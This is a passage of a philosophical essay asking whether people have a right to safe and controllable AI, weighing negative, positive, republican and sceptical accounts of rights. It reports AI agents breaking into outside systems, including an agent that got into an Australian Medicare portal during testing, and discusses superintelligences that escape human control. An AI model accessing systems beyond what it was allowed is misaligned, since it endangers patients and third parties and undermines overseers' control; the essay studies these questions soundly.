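4. So somebody must also stop attackers, which takes police, courts and prisons.
5. Police and courts sometimes fail, so somebody must help the people they have failed.

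Shue concludes that every basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people of the thing in question, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who lose it anyway. Human rights bodies now use a version of this, "respect, protect, fulfil". Shue accepts that the duty not to attack may be the core of the right to security, but denies that it is the whole right.

Shue seems to build his conclusion, that rights include guarantees, into his definition of a right as a demand for a guarantee. He answers in an endnote that he derived the definition from his detailed cases and put it first only to give readers an outline. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on whether readers agree with him about the cases. Someone who thinks that the victim of an unpoliced assault has a complaint only against her attacker will not be persuaded.

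For Shue, a right is "basic" when people can't enjoy any other right without it. If a gang can beat you up for voting, you don't enjoy the right to vote, even if the constitution guarantees it. Giving up security to gain another right is therefore self-defeating. Shue also counts food as a basic right. Mark Wicclair, one of his correspondents, objected that people with no guarantee of food could still enjoy a right not to be tortured. But they would stop enjoying that right once a torturer offered food to anyone who would submit. The same problem affects consent to AI. If the only doctor a patient can afford is an untested AI system, she agrees to the risk in some sense by using it, but her agreement is poor evidence that her safety was secure.

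None of this makes safe AI a basic right. People can vote, marry and worship in a world with no AI, so safe AI can hardly be a condition of every other right. Shue's argument supports a basic right to physical security, and the question is whether AI has become a standard threat to that security. AI agents have broken into outside systems, and after disclosures by four companies, more break-ins are easy to foresee. Companies can largely avoid them by keeping agents in sealed environments. If agents break into systems that run hospital equipment, Shue's argument applies fairly directly.

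Extinction fits the definition less well. People disagree about whether it is foreseeable, and it is even harder to call it remediable. If "remediable" means that somebody can repair the damage afterwards, extinction could never be a standard threat, and the right would cover every danger except the gravest. It makes more sense to read the word as meaning that social arrangements can prevent the threat. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that human rights largely protect people from having risks imposed on them, not from harm as such, partly because institutions need to know in advance what they must do. On that view, a government can fail its citizens by allowing a gamble with their lives, even if no harm results.

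### What it costs to be left alone

Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein argued in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that negative rights cost money to enforce, though people who accept the negative view often call them cheap. A homeowner's right that nobody take her house depends on police, courts and a land registry, which taxpayers fund. If the government did nothing, she could not use that right. So the cost of AI inspectors is not an objection to having them, because enforcing every other right costs money too.

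Holmes and Sunstein went further and said that people have a right to something once a working legal system spends shared resources on defending it. Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010) quotes this definition and replies that a person can be safe from murder without help from a legal system, because most people think murder is wrong.

The definition has a more serious fault for the positive view. If rights exist only where a state pays to defend them, Australians have no right to protection from AI until parliament funds the new regulator, and they lose that right if a later parliament cuts the budget. Campaigners want to say that parliament owes people the regulator and would wrong them by abolishing it. They can use Holmes and Sunstein's point about costs, but they have to drop the definition and find another basis for the moral claim.

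### Old rights and new duties

Joseph Raz's interest theory offers one basis for a right to be protected. For Raz, a right is an interest weighty enough to put others under a duty, so one right can ground several duties. In a passage that Phillips quotes, Raz calls the right to personal security the foundation of several duties, such as those not to assault, rape or imprison anyone. Raz also thought that an old right can generate new duties when circumstances change. When the United Nations adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966, nobody owed anyone a duty to test AI agents. People's interest in staying alive was as great then as it is now, but the threats to their lives have changed, and so has what others can do about them.

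Jeremy Waldron describes a right as producing *waves* of duties. The right against torture first forbids torture. Because some people torture anyway, it also requires others to investigate, prosecute and look after the victims. With AI, the duties would change over the life of a system. The developer must not release a dangerous model. Once hospitals and banks are using a system, somebody has to watch for failures and be able to withdraw it. If the weights are on the open internet and nobody can withdraw the model, the remaining duties are to warn people and strengthen the systems it might attack.

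At that last stage, the negative view could explain why the publisher of the weights still owes something, by comparing the publisher to someone who has dug a pit, but it couldn't explain why anyone else would. On Waldron's account, the duty can pass to whoever can still help. If the publisher has gone bankrupt, a government that can warn the hospitals should do so.

Raz supports the positive view less than he seems to, however. In the same passage he denies that a person's right to personal security obliges others to protect her from *every* accident, and he adds that the duties behind a right often aren't enough to secure what it is a right to. Shue's guarantee is much stronger. On Raz's theory, a defender of the right has to show, for each proposed duty, that the person's interest justifies the burden on the particular company or government that would carry it.

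Phillips doubts that a single right can correspond to all these duties, because a person can waive some of them and not others. Suppose a patient agrees to try an experimental diagnostic system. She releases the hospital from its duty not to expose her to that system's errors, but not from its duties to keep checking the results and to treat her if the system gets her illness wrong. It seems incorrect to say either that she has waived her right to safe AI or that she has kept it. Phillips therefore prefers to match each duty with its own right, so that the patient waives one right and keeps two.

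This multiplies rights, as Phillips acknowledges, and it goes against the practice of human rights bodies. But it suits AI well. "The right to safe and controllable AI" would become a label for several rights: a right not to be endangered by a company, a right to have somebody test its systems, and a right to help if you are harmed. People could then accept some of these rights and reject the rest, as most seem to want to do.

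### Who would owe what

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. A company trained the agent (the developer), the hospital runs it (the deployer), and the state regulates both. Shue's three duties would fall on them roughly as follows.

| | Developer | Hospital | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoid depriving** | Do not release an agent that prescribes lethal doses | Do not run it where nobody can catch a lethal dose | Do not run such agents in public clinics or make hospitals use them |
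| **Protect** | Test it in a sealed environment, monitor it after release, keep the power to withdraw it | Log every renewal, give a pharmacist the power to stop it, report errors | Require independent tests, license the agent, inspect hospitals, order a shutdown |
| **Aid** | Correct the fault, warn other hospitals, pay compensation | Tell the patients and treat them | Investigate, provide courts, pay victims if the company cannot |

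Under the negative view, the developer and the hospital already have many of the duties the table lists for them, as a condition of running a risky system. The two views differ once they stop running it. If the company withdraws the agent and nobody is still using it, the pharmacist has nothing left to check. The state still has a duty to protect, because another company may start selling a worse agent, and inspectors hired only after the first deaths come too late to prevent them. A government that funds courts and inquiries but cannot stop a system has provided aid and some deterrence, but in Manheim and Homewood's terms it has oversight without control.

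Shue also thought that protection means more than policing. He argued that societies must design their institutions so that people do not have strong incentives to deprive others of their rights. This demand is awkward for a government that tells AI companies to test carefully while pressing them to beat foreign rivals. Suppose a company would lose its lead, and with it a large public contract, by running a six-month test. The government has then given the company a reason to skip a test that its own inspectors are supposed to enforce. On Shue's account, that government is failing in its duty to protect even if its inspectors are excellent.

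It matters which state the last column refers to. Australia can secure its own portals and license what Australian hospitals use, but it can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California. The United States can, though Americans might ask why they should pay to protect Australians. Woodward (2002) argues in *Shue on Basic Rights* that Shue's guarantee implies a duty to establish a world government. Such a government would need coercive power, which would threaten some of the rights it was meant to guarantee, so Woodward concludes that nobody could guarantee all of them at once.

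The objection is stronger for AI than for assault, since a national police force can deal with most assaults. A defender of the right can fall back on requiring only what is feasible. Phillips describes the philosopher John Tasioulas's view that a human right grounds whatever *feasible* duties would protect the holder's interest in the circumstances. Without a world government, governments can still share test results and promise one another to inspect the companies on their own soil. But such an arrangement protects people only as well as its least careful member does, which falls short of what Shue calls a "guarantee".

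### Three attempts to write the right down

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, five principles for automated systems that could significantly affect the American public's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. The first, "safe and effective systems", begins: "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." It calls for testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, and independent evaluation, with the results made public where possible. These checks should be able to lead to a decision not to deploy a system or to remove it from use.

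That makes it a positive right in content, and a fairly demanding one. But the opening sentence does not identify who should do the protecting, and the document states that it is non-binding and creates no legal right. The *Blueprint* would give an American injured by an untested system no claim, in Hohfeld's sense, against the system's developer or the government, and it offers nothing to the woman in Australia.

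An earlier proposal, published online while the White House was still inviting ideas, has the opposite emphasis. *The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk* objected that the rights under discussion, such as freedom from unaudited or discriminatory systems, ignored the danger to humanity's future. It proposed that "we" have a right to a long-term future of human flourishing, and left "we" vague on purpose, so that it could mean present Americans or every future human being. The duties are more definite than the holders:

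- Leading safety researchers, working with American regulators, must come to understand the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want), produce a model of an aligned system and define failsafes for it.
- Developers of transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to remake society, must build to that model.
- Outside researchers and regulators must audit each system before its commercial use.

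It is hard to see how researchers could owe anyone a discovery. They can owe an effort, but those who work hard on alignment and fail have not wronged anyone. The proposal partly accepts this. It says that if nobody ever solves the problem, the right implies that nobody should build transformative AI, and that if the technology arrives before a solution, deployment has to wait. So in the cases that matter most, the right works as a prohibition, although it reads like a research programme. The proposal describes itself as highly speculative, says that help from the Supreme Court is not expected, and warns that an overcautious regulator could slow AI for no good reason.

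In both texts, the main check comes before a system reaches the public. Requiring companies to test before deployment would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the danger came from the evaluation itself. A right to protection therefore has to cover how companies use their systems internally, including how they test them.

Of the three, Alexander and Simon make the boldest claim but say the least about what it requires. In a paper mainly about whether rights for AI systems would rule out an off-switch, they assert that human beings have an "absolute" right to be protected by their states from AI harms. They hold that everyone has this right, not just Americans, and base it on treaties already in force. They cite the general rights to life and security, as well as the Genocide Convention, whose ban on genocide is one of the few rules of international law that no state may ever set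 aside. They add that a state may be responsible when it fails to protect civilians from being killed by non-state actors, which they think would probably include AI.

These premises are weaker than the conclusion. Alexander and Simon say that a failure to protect violates international law only "in some cases", which is well short of an absolute right. The Genocide Convention covers acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so it would not obviously apply to a catastrophe that nobody intended. They also exclude duties between private parties and do not discuss who should do any testing or licensing. It is still plausible that states have *some* legal duty to protect people from lethal AI, but the extent of that duty is unsettled.

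### Needing protection and having a right to it

All three statements depend on the assumption that needing protection gives someone a right to it. Cohen, in *Must Rights Impose Enforceable Positive Duties* (2004), denies Shue's claim that rights necessarily bring positive duties. Needing something in order to enjoy a right does not show that the right includes it. For instance, you have a right to marry, and you can't enjoy it unless somebody wants to marry you, but nobody has a duty to do so. Similarly, the Australian woman may be unable to enjoy her right against dangerous agents unless somebody inspects the companies that make them. That gives her an excellent reason to vote for inspectors, but it doesn't follow that a government without them has violated her rights.

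In *Henry Shue on Basic Rights*, Kiper (2011) defends Shue and thinks that Cohen has misread him. Kiper reads Shue's first premise as a conditional: if human beings have at least one right, then they also have a right to whatever is necessary for enjoying it. He finds this robust because it spares Shue from proving that any rights exist. But Cohen can accept that rights exist and still reject the conditional, because the unwilling spouse is a counterexample to it.

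A better reply gives up the general premise and returns to Raz. The interest that grounds others' duty not to kill the woman can also justify a duty to protect her, if it is strong enough to outweigh the burden on whoever must protect her. No one's interest in marrying could justify forcing another person into a marriage. But the woman's interest in staying alive is about as strong as any interest, and the burden of protecting her is mostly taxes and product delays. She also couldn't have protected herself. She had no way of knowing that the agent existed, and if she had known, the law would have forbidden her to break into OpenAI's computers and switch it off. A state that forbids people to defend themselves in this way has taken on some responsibility for defending them. Even Nozick, who wanted as little government as possible, defended a state that protects everyone in its territory, partly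 as compensation for stopping them from enforcing their own rights.

This reply seems good enough to rescue a right to protection, but a narrower one than Shue's, because each duty depends on facts about costs and dangers. A government might owe its citizens independent tests of the most capable models but no oversight of spelling checkers. If someone showed that a certain kind of licensing was expensive and prevented almost no harm, the government would no longer have a duty to provide it, and the right to security would remain intact.

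It also leaves open how serious a failure to protect is compared with an attack. Notes from a class on Shue at Pomona College raise the possibility that violating a negative duty is generally worse than violating a positive one, even if both belong to the same right. They also show why this can't hold in every case, since a feeble old man who tries to thrash you does little harm, while someone who walks past a child drowning in the bath does a great deal. On this view, when OpenAI's agent went through the portal's files and nobody noticed, OpenAI wronged the woman more than her government did. A government that had a credible warning of a lethal system and failed to inspect it would be much harder to excuse.

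## The freedom view: a right against unchecked power

Defenders of the freedom view think you have a complaint against anyone with unchecked power over you, even if they never use it. A neighbour who could beat you up but is reliably good-tempered has not hurt you and has hardly endangered you. Defenders think you still have a complaint, because he decides whether you are safe. They would say the same about a company whose AI systems could get into anyone's hospital records but never did. On their view, the company owes people a way to stop it, however well it behaves.

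### The kindly master

The view belongs to republicanism, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him do as he pleases. Pettit says the slave is not free at all, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and would answer to nobody. The slave knows this, so he studies the master's moods and takes care not to annoy him, and the master controls him without having to do anything. If freedom instead means that nobody obstructs you, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts.

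Pettit calls this condition domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) adopts his definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. So people can interfere without dominating. If an alcoholic gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to keep it, the friend restricts the alcoholic's choices on the alcoholic's own instructions. A tax collector takes your money, but the government can't tax you at will if citizens can challenge the tax and vote out the government that set it.

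The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that an unused power in itself takes away freedom. They defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, and argue that a slave is unfree to the extent that his master is likely to interfere. If they are right, the freedom view mostly restates the negative view, since a company that was very unlikely to misuse its systems would do very little wrong by having them. Republicans answer that a slave whose master is sure to stay kind is still unfree. That seems right, but "could interfere" then needs some limit, because a surgeon could kill you on the operating table. Power takes away freedom only when its holder can use it with impunity, as the master can. A surgeon who deliberately killed a patient would go to prison.

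### Risks that other people choose for you

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and throwing rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, take her complaint literally. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and Arizona had no procedure for consulting the people who lived on the test routes.

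On the negative view, the strength of the family's complaint depends on how dangerous the cars were. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family has a further complaint, which they would have even if the cars turned out to be fairly safe. The company decided at its own discretion which streets would be safe for the boy to cross, and his parents could not refuse or make anyone answer their objections. Dependence alone would not justify this complaint. A swimmer depends on a coach who exposes her to some risk, but she can find another coach, whereas the family would have had to move house.

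Maheshwari and Nyholm use this to amend Hansson's rule about social systems of risk-taking, adding that such a system must not involve domination. They also doubt that money is a sufficient remedy, because a resident compensated by the company is as much at its mercy as before. A say in the decision would help, as would an institution that can check the people who make it.

The problem of paralysis also arises here, because someone who throws a frisbee in a park exposes strangers to a small risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such acts may involve a little domination, which the benefits outweigh. This concession is risky, because AI developers promise much larger benefits and could use the same argument. A safer reply is that the frisbee player dominates nobody. Strangers can tell him to stop, complain to the park keeper or throw a frisbee themselves, so he has no power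 over them that they don't also have over him.

Their account also has trouble explaining why it is wrong to impose a risk on infants, because Pettit's theory is about how adults should treat one another. In 2018, for example, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two healthy embryos, who were born as twin girls, and critics accused him of playing genetic roulette with them. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that a risk can be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. The freedom view must therefore be combined with the negative or positive view if infants are to have any claim to safe AI.

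The case of the woman in Australia fits the account well. OpenAI decided at its own discretion how to run its agent and whether to report the breach. If parliament passes the planned law, OpenAI will have less arbitrary power over her, even if its agents are no safer. On the negative view, that change would matter only if it reduced her risk.

### Powerful owners and powerful machines

Hamilton looks for domination in products people already use. A man who wants to surprise his partner with an engagement ring shops in a private browser window, because otherwise advertisements for rings will appear on his other devices. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't control. Hamilton is more worried that the owners of social media platforms could influence an election in a country where they don't live, and that national governments can't easily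 hold them to account, because the companies work across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond.

The masters here are human beings, but an AI system that nobody could correct might itself have power over people. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many researchers have since tried to ensure that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks this misses the point because "the pets of kind owners are still pets" and a friendly superintelligence would still have power over us.

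Sparrow sees some merit in a friendly system that would ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, as civil servants do for a parliament, but thinks it isn't enough for the powerful to listen. Citizens who aren't convinced by their government's reasons must be able to stop it and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence would be able to thwart any such attempt. Even if it were certain never to want to harm anyone, it would still have the power to do so. People would be free only if it were unable to act against them, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

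Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same argument applies to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him, however good he is. So if people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, they should not want God to exist either. Anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, perhaps the premise that people should never want to be dominated.

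This is a good objection to the claim that domination is always the worst option, but it gives less support to anyone who wants to build a superintelligence. God, in the philosophical conception that Luck uses, is perfectly good by definition, while a machine's friendliness would depend on an engineering project that might fail. Also, no company is deciding whether to create God. A company that decides to create a master for everyone else is exercising power, and people can object to that even if they come to like the master.

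### Whether a machine can dominate

Pettit describes domination as subjection to somebody's will. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they don't have wills. They conclude that governments could make people freer by automating decisions. A claimant has reason to flatter a benefits clerk, who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood, but no reason to flatter a formula. But automation makes people freer only if the formula doesn't pass on the will of whoever wrote it. Sparks and Jayaram say that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the results.

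Their argument is most convincing for simple systems that apply a fixed rule. An AI agent that plans, pursues a goal over many steps and finds its way around obstacles is harder to classify. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish minimal agents, which have something like beliefs and intentions and can act on their own, from moral agents, which can also respond to moral considerations. They mostly treat autonomous machines as minimal agents. A slave whose master lost all capacity for moral judgement would still be dominated, so domination probably requires only minimal agency. In that case, some machines could dominate people, even if nobody could blame the machines for it.

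Suppose instead that a runaway system is more like a hurricane, which endangers people but doesn't, strictly speaking, dominate them. The people at risk would still have a complaint against the developers, who released the system at their own discretion. Even if the system could dominate people, it couldn't bear the duty that a claim-right requires, because a minimal agent can't owe anyone a moral duty. The duty falls on the people who build and run AI systems either way, so whether machines can dominate matters less to a right to controllable AI than one might expect.

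### Control by whom

If OpenAI solved its control problem completely, every agent would do exactly what the company told it to do, and the company could stop any of them within a second. On the negative view, most of the woman's complaint would disappear, provided that the company's instructions were harmless. On the freedom view, she would be no freer, because OpenAI would still have unchecked power over her and could exercise it more effectively.

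The view requires that the people a system affects, or their representatives, can contest its use and have it stopped. This power also has to be usable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the authority to override a system must lie with identifiable human institutions, and that exercising it must not require abilities they lack. A parliament with a legal right to shut down a system cannot use that right effectively if it has no means of telling when it should.

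Democracies can safely hand power to unelected experts such as central bankers because legislators can roughly follow what the experts are doing, judge the results and take the power back. Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligence with limited authority to govern, including accountability, the possibility of correction and non-domination. These are separate safeguards for a central bank, so one may hold when another fails, but for a superintelligence they would tend to fail together because they all depend on the same human capacity to oversee it. Rost thinks better institutions might solve some of the problems, but that nobody yet has a theory of what it would mean to contest the decisions of something vastly more capable than humans.

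Much of the writing on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, is about a different controller. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* distinguishes the control that designers, operators, governments and the subjects of a decision might need. In Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the controller is the system's principal, the person it works for. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers her letters. She can't check every reply without losing the benefit of having an agent, so she sets rules in advance, reviews the logs and adjusts the rules. The students and journalists whose requests the agent declines have no part in this. That is acceptable for letters, because they can write to someone else, but not for an agent that might break into their hospital's computers.

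One argument for human control is that somebody must be to blame when a machine does harm. Writers on autonomous weapons worried about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine kills someone unjustly and no human is responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that such gaps exist, arguing that either the death was an accident or some human is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is to blame for having started to drink. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine acts with less moral control than it ought to have and so exposes people to unacceptable risks. Human control is only one of the four ways they list to close this gap. The others are giving the machine moral agency, engineering it to be safe, and social control.

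If risk is the only reason for human control, a company may remove the humans as soon as engineering reduces risk better than they do. The freedom view gives a reason that still holds when machines improve, because even a perfectly safe system could have unchecked power over people, as a kind master does. But this reason supports control only by people who answer to those the system affects. An employee who can switch the system off but answers only to his employer does not make the affected people any freer.

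In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) had earlier asked which reasons a system under such control must respond to. On the standard account, the system must track the reasons of the relevant people. These might be motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires people act on, or normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons, because a person driven by addiction acts on her desires without being in control.

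This makes sense as a theory of responsibility, but it is hard to reconcile with the freedom view. A machine that tracked the normative reasons perfectly might override what everybody wanted whenever they were mistaken, just as a benevolent dictator would. The standard account's second condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it well enough to be responsible for it, but that person may be one of the company's own engineers. A system could therefore be under meaningful human control in this sense while dominating nearly everyone. The reasons also may not always settle what to do, a problem that *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises for both conditions. Somebody then has to choose, and who that is matters a great deal on the freedom view.

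### Asking eight billion people

If it is wrong to decide for others without asking, perhaps developers should ask. Rost mentions researchers who hold that nobody may build a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. If that means every person must agree, it leads to Hansson's stalemate, because even one refusal in a million would mean 8,000 vetoes. Much of the consent would also be worthless, since consent counts for little unless people understand the risk and can refuse without serious consequences. In another of Maheshwari and Nyholm's cases, janitors didn't know that they were cleaning offices where people had been infected with the coronavirus, and those who suspected a danger risked losing their jobs if they stayed away. People who objected to a superintelligence would have even less choice than the janitors, because they couldn't leave the world that contained it.

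In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which makes a weaker demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed it. A defender of the negative view would accept the safety requirement. The public support requirement goes further, because it implies that even a safe superintelligence would need permission.

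Critics reply that nobody can show that such a system is controllable without building one, so the ban would either be permanent or need an exception for an approved builder. That exception would concentrate enormous power in one place. They add that the Statement leaves "public support" undefined, and that countries that ignored the ban would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. The objection about an approved builder should trouble defenders of the freedom view most, since they oppose that kind of power. They can answer that several companies answerable to nobody are no better, and that an approved builder could at least operate under terms that let other people stop it, but the Statement doesn't set out those terms. An opinion poll showing public support would establish only that people approved of the project on the day of the poll, and they could approve of it without having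 any power to stop it.

A binding vote is better, even though the people who lose it have not individually consented to the result. The freedom view doesn't require individual consent. Pettit requires that citizens share control of the state equally, and someone who loses a fair vote has had her share and can campaign to reverse the result. Knowing more than the voters doesn't entitle developers to skip the vote. The political philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that he is entitled to be the boss.

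But voters can give permission in this way only if they can take it back. A majority might license a frontier model for two years and then revoke the licence. If the majority voted to create a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, it would destroy the shared control that gave the vote its authority. The losers, and everyone too young to vote, could not undo the decision at a later election. For a similar reason, John Stuart Mill argued that a person cannot freely sell himself into slavery. So the freedom view allows a public to vote to accept quite large risks, but not irreversible subjection.

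The woman in Australia would have no vote in an American referendum. If Americans approved a dangerous training run by a large majority, their decision would be as arbitrary to her as the company's. Hamilton notes that republicans have long wanted to protect states from domination by other states and by international companies, and criticises proposals for AI regulation that stop at the border. Giving every country a veto would bring back the problem of universal consent, with about two hundred parties instead of eight billion. A more modest arrangement would require the United States to tell other governments about dangerous projects, and would let those governments take objections to a body that could order a halt. Her government would then have some control on her behalf. American voters might well refuse to give foreigners that much say over American companies, though they would surely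 want the same say over a laboratory in China.

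## The sceptical view: no distinct right is needed or possible

A sceptic may favour compulsory testing, or even a ban on superintelligence, and still deny that the Australian woman has a right to safe and controllable AI beyond the rights she had before anyone built an AI agent. Some sceptics think she doesn't need another right. Others think that nobody could owe her safe and controllable AI, or that safety from a danger to everyone isn't something one person can claim as a right.

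### Whether older rights already cover the harms

If a company's AI agent switched off the ventilators in a hospital, the patients could appeal to their right to life, and if it copied their records, they could appeal to their right to privacy. Sceptics see AI as one more machine, and people don't need a separate right not to be killed by a lawnmower, because the right not to be killed already covers that.

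International bodies have largely treated digital technology this way. *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* (Shany, 2023) describes a series of non-binding United Nations resolutions that extend offline rights to online life. Courts and expert committees have also read new protections into old treaties. *How far can you go?* (Shany, 2025) reports that they have found a prohibition on air pollution in the right to privacy in the home, and protection for conscientious objectors in freedom of conscience. If the right to privacy can cover air pollution, it can presumably also bar an AI agent from someone's medical file. Sceptics also worry that campaigning for a new right could backfire, because it implies that existing rights leave a gap, and companies can quote campaigners on that until the new right is recognised.

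Shany takes these points seriously but still wants new rights. He wrote his white paper, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), after consulting human rights centres in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. He argues that existing rights protect many of the interests that AI threatens, but protect some of them only partly. For example, a court must give reasons for its judgment, but human rights law contains no general right to an explanation from a private company whose AI system turns someone down.

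He also finds the existing rights too imprecise, and thinks the newer rules on AI don't fill the gap. A human rights treaty typically has ten to thirty substantive articles, which often set out what each right covers and when a state may restrict it. The UN's Global Digital Compact is much vaguer than this. The European Union's AI Act is much more technical, and doesn't always make clear which right a given rule protects. Shany therefore proposes seven rights:

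- access to AI systems
- protection of privacy from harmful uses of AI
- freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness
- algorithmic transparency and explanations
- freedom from manipulation by algorithms
- a human decision, and contact with a human being, in important matters
- accountability for harms that the use of AI causes

None of these is a right to be safe from AI. Safety appears mainly under access, as one of the qualities people may expect of the systems available to them. That helps a patient whose doctor uses a diagnostic system, but it does little for the woman in Australia, who never asked for access to OpenAI's agent.

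Two of the other rights, transparency and accountability, are closer to her situation. Transparency would require companies to tell relevant members of the public about incidents. Accountability includes risk assessment, testing before launch and continuing oversight. But Shany adds that these measures need not depend on any particular person's claim, because they are part of a state's general obligation to ensure human rights. So somebody would have to test the agent, but she might have no personal claim to that testing.

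Shany partly agrees with the sceptics about safety. He thinks interpreters can fairly easily read safety into the rights to life and health, and that a new text would mainly clarify its scope and limits.

Parker and Danks (2019), in *How Technological Advances Can Reveal Rights*, reply to the sceptics differently. They suppose that you have an interest in strangers not teleporting into your house. Nobody now has a duty not to do this, because nobody can. If someone invented teleportation, other people would acquire the duty, but on Parker and Danks's account you had the right all along and the invention only "revealed" it. Their realistic example is police surveillance. Following a suspect for weeks once took so many officers that the police did it only for a strong reason. A GPS tracker makes it cheap, so suspects now need the law to protect them as the expense once did.

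The Medicare breach fits this account well. OpenAI's agent got into the portal to find out what Australia pays for skin medicines. A skilled human intruder's time is expensive, and few people would have spent it on that. However, if the account only adds a new duty to an old right, a sceptic can accept all of it and still say that no new right is necessary.

### Rights inflation

People who fear rights inflation think that each new right devalues the existing ones. If every serious grievance is called a human rights violation, governments may stop taking the accusation seriously. Human rights organisations also have limited staff, so time spent on chatbots leaves less time for work on torture.

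The worry that recognising new rights devalues existing ones is hard to believe as a claim about moral rights. Raz, in *The Nature of Rights*, accepts that some rights are trivial, because a right has only the weight of the interest behind it. A trivial right does not weaken a prisoner's interest in not being tortured. The worry makes more sense in law and politics, where attention and goodwill can run out. Even there, Theilen (2021), in *The Inflation of Human Rights*, questions why people keep asking whether there are too many human rights when they might just as well ask whether there are too few.

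A sceptic also can't easily combine this objection with the previous one. If no new rights are created, judges must fit every new danger into an old right, and the old rights expand. Shany calls the results "mega-rights" and gives the example of privacy, which has become hard to delimit and apply. He would rather have representative bodies write new rights than have judges and experts enlarge old ones, partly because governments may resist interpretations they never agreed to. Some of the people he consulted disagreed and preferred to build gradually on existing law.

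Rights inflation is less of a danger if a proposed right has to pass some test before it counts as a human right. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Shany drew three criteria from how lawmakers had justified earlier rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He explained in *From digital rights to international human rights* that the moral claims have to show why every human being should have the right inalienably and why others should bear the duties, and that the analysis has to weigh costs and benefits.

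A right to safe AI does well on the moral claims, since everyone has an interest in staying alive, although the matching duties are disputed. The analysis is harder because nobody knows how much danger a given amount of testing removes. Political support is also doubtful, as participants in Shany's consultations broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely, and he recommends starting with a non-binding text. He says the criteria are mostly descriptive. They may help predict whether states will recognise a right, but a philosopher who thinks the right makes no sense would have no reason to change her mind if states recognised it.

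The most encouraging precedent for campaigners is the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The UN General Assembly recognised it in a resolution in July 2022, and the International Court of Justice affirmed it in an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. Pollution resembles AI risk in that it crosses borders and harms many people who never agreed to it. States recognised the new right even though lawyers could already use the right to privacy in the home against air pollution.

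Still, neither the resolution nor the opinion is binding, and Shany notes that the status of such rights can remain contested for many years. The court also called the right essential for the enjoyment of other human rights, which a sceptic could take to mean that those other rights already provide the protection. Moreover, a regulator can measure the soot in a street and set a limit, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring the safety of a frontier model.

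### Who could owe it

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to universal rights to goods and services in general. If you have a right not to be assaulted, you can claim it against everyone, and when somebody hits you it is clear who has wronged you. But if you have a right to food and go hungry, it isn't clear who has wronged you until an institution has given some person or agency the job of feeding you. Until then, O'Neill thinks, you don't have a real claim, however much you need the food.

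Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, sets out three conditions that a claimable human right to some good would have to meet:

1. One or more agents owe the good to each human being, and wrong anyone who goes without it.
2. They owe it independently of any specific institutional arrangements.
3. Each person, or her representative, may use threats or coercion to get it from them.

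No agent can feed everyone who needs food, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Perhaps each agent has a duty to feed some people of its own choosing, but then no particular hungry person can say that the agent wronged her by not feeding her. Collins adds that claims to protection have the same problem, because protection is expensive and no agent can protect everybody. Rights against interference don't have this problem, because anyone can leave everyone else alone.

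O'Neill's objection therefore does not refute the negative view, but it seriously threatens the positive view. Suppose the world has enough skilled testers to examine twenty AI systems a year, and companies release a hundred. The companies may have wronged the people whom the other eighty systems endanger, but if every team of testers worked as hard as it could, no team has wronged anybody.

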